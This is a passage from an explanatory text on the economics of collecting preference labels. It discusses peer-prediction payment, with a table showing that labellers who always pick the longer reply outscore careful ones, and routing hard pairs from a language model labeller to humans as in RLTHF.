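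A better payment rewards only agreement beyond chance. The developer measures how often the two teachers agree on the same pair, then subtracts how often one teacher's answer on one pair matches the other's answer on an unrelated pair. If the order of the replies is random, two independent teachers' answers on unrelated pairs match half the time.

| What both teachers do | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement on unrelated pairs | Score |
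|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully (90% and 80% accurate) | 74% | 50% | 24 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the left reply | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer reply | 100% | 50% | 50 |

Always choosing left is still an equilibrium, because a careful teacher whose partner always chooses left also scores zero, but it now scores lower than careful work by both teachers. The subtraction doesn't solve the problem shown in the last row. Length varies from pair to pair just as quality does, so two teachers who choose by length seem to share real information, and they score twice as high as two careful teachers.

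Teachers might arrive at this rule without talking to each other, because length is easy to see and each could expect others to use it. Peer prediction is therefore risky as the only basis for paying for preference labels. It also costs money, because it needs at least two labels on some pairs. A developer who already has overlapping labels could base a small part of the pay on it and check the highest scorers with known-answer questions.

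### Sending some pairs to a language model

A language model can label pairs for much less than a person. Suppose its labels cost $0.01 each and are right 80% of the time. If its errors were random, each dollar would buy 72 times as much evidence as it buys from the 20 mixed teachers at $0.50 a label. But a language model tends to make the same mistake on similar pairs, and the reward model learns the mistake. A majority vote of five independent people who are each right 80% of the time is right 94% of the time, while asking the same language model five times may leave the accuracy at 80%.

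It therefore makes sense to use the language model where it is reliable and people where it isn't. Suppose the model is right on 95% of the pairs in an easy four-fifths of the data and on 50% of the hard fifth that remains, for an overall accuracy of 86%. Sending the hard fifth to human teachers who are right 90% of the time raises overall accuracy to 94%. Sending them a random fifth raises it only to about 87%, so nearly all the benefit depends on identifying the hard pairs.

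In *RLTHF* (2025), a language model first labels all the pairs from general instructions, and the developer trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model's scores help identify groups of pairs that the language model probably labelled correctly and groups that it probably got wrong. People label the pairs it probably got wrong, and the process repeats. The paper claims this matches the quality of fully human labels while avoiding most of the human work.

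The method should find isolated mistakes, because they conflict with what the reward model has learned from other pairs. It is less likely to find a consistent bias. If the language model always prefers the more confident reply, the reward model will learn the same preference. Its scores will then match the wrong labels, so people may never see those pairs.

A developer can look for such errors by sending people a random sample of the pairs that seem safe. A teacher who is right 90% of the time would disagree with the language model on 10% of these pairs if the model were always right, and on 18% if the model were wrong on a tenth of them. Telling these cases apart takes about 200 human labels, or $200 at $1.00 each.
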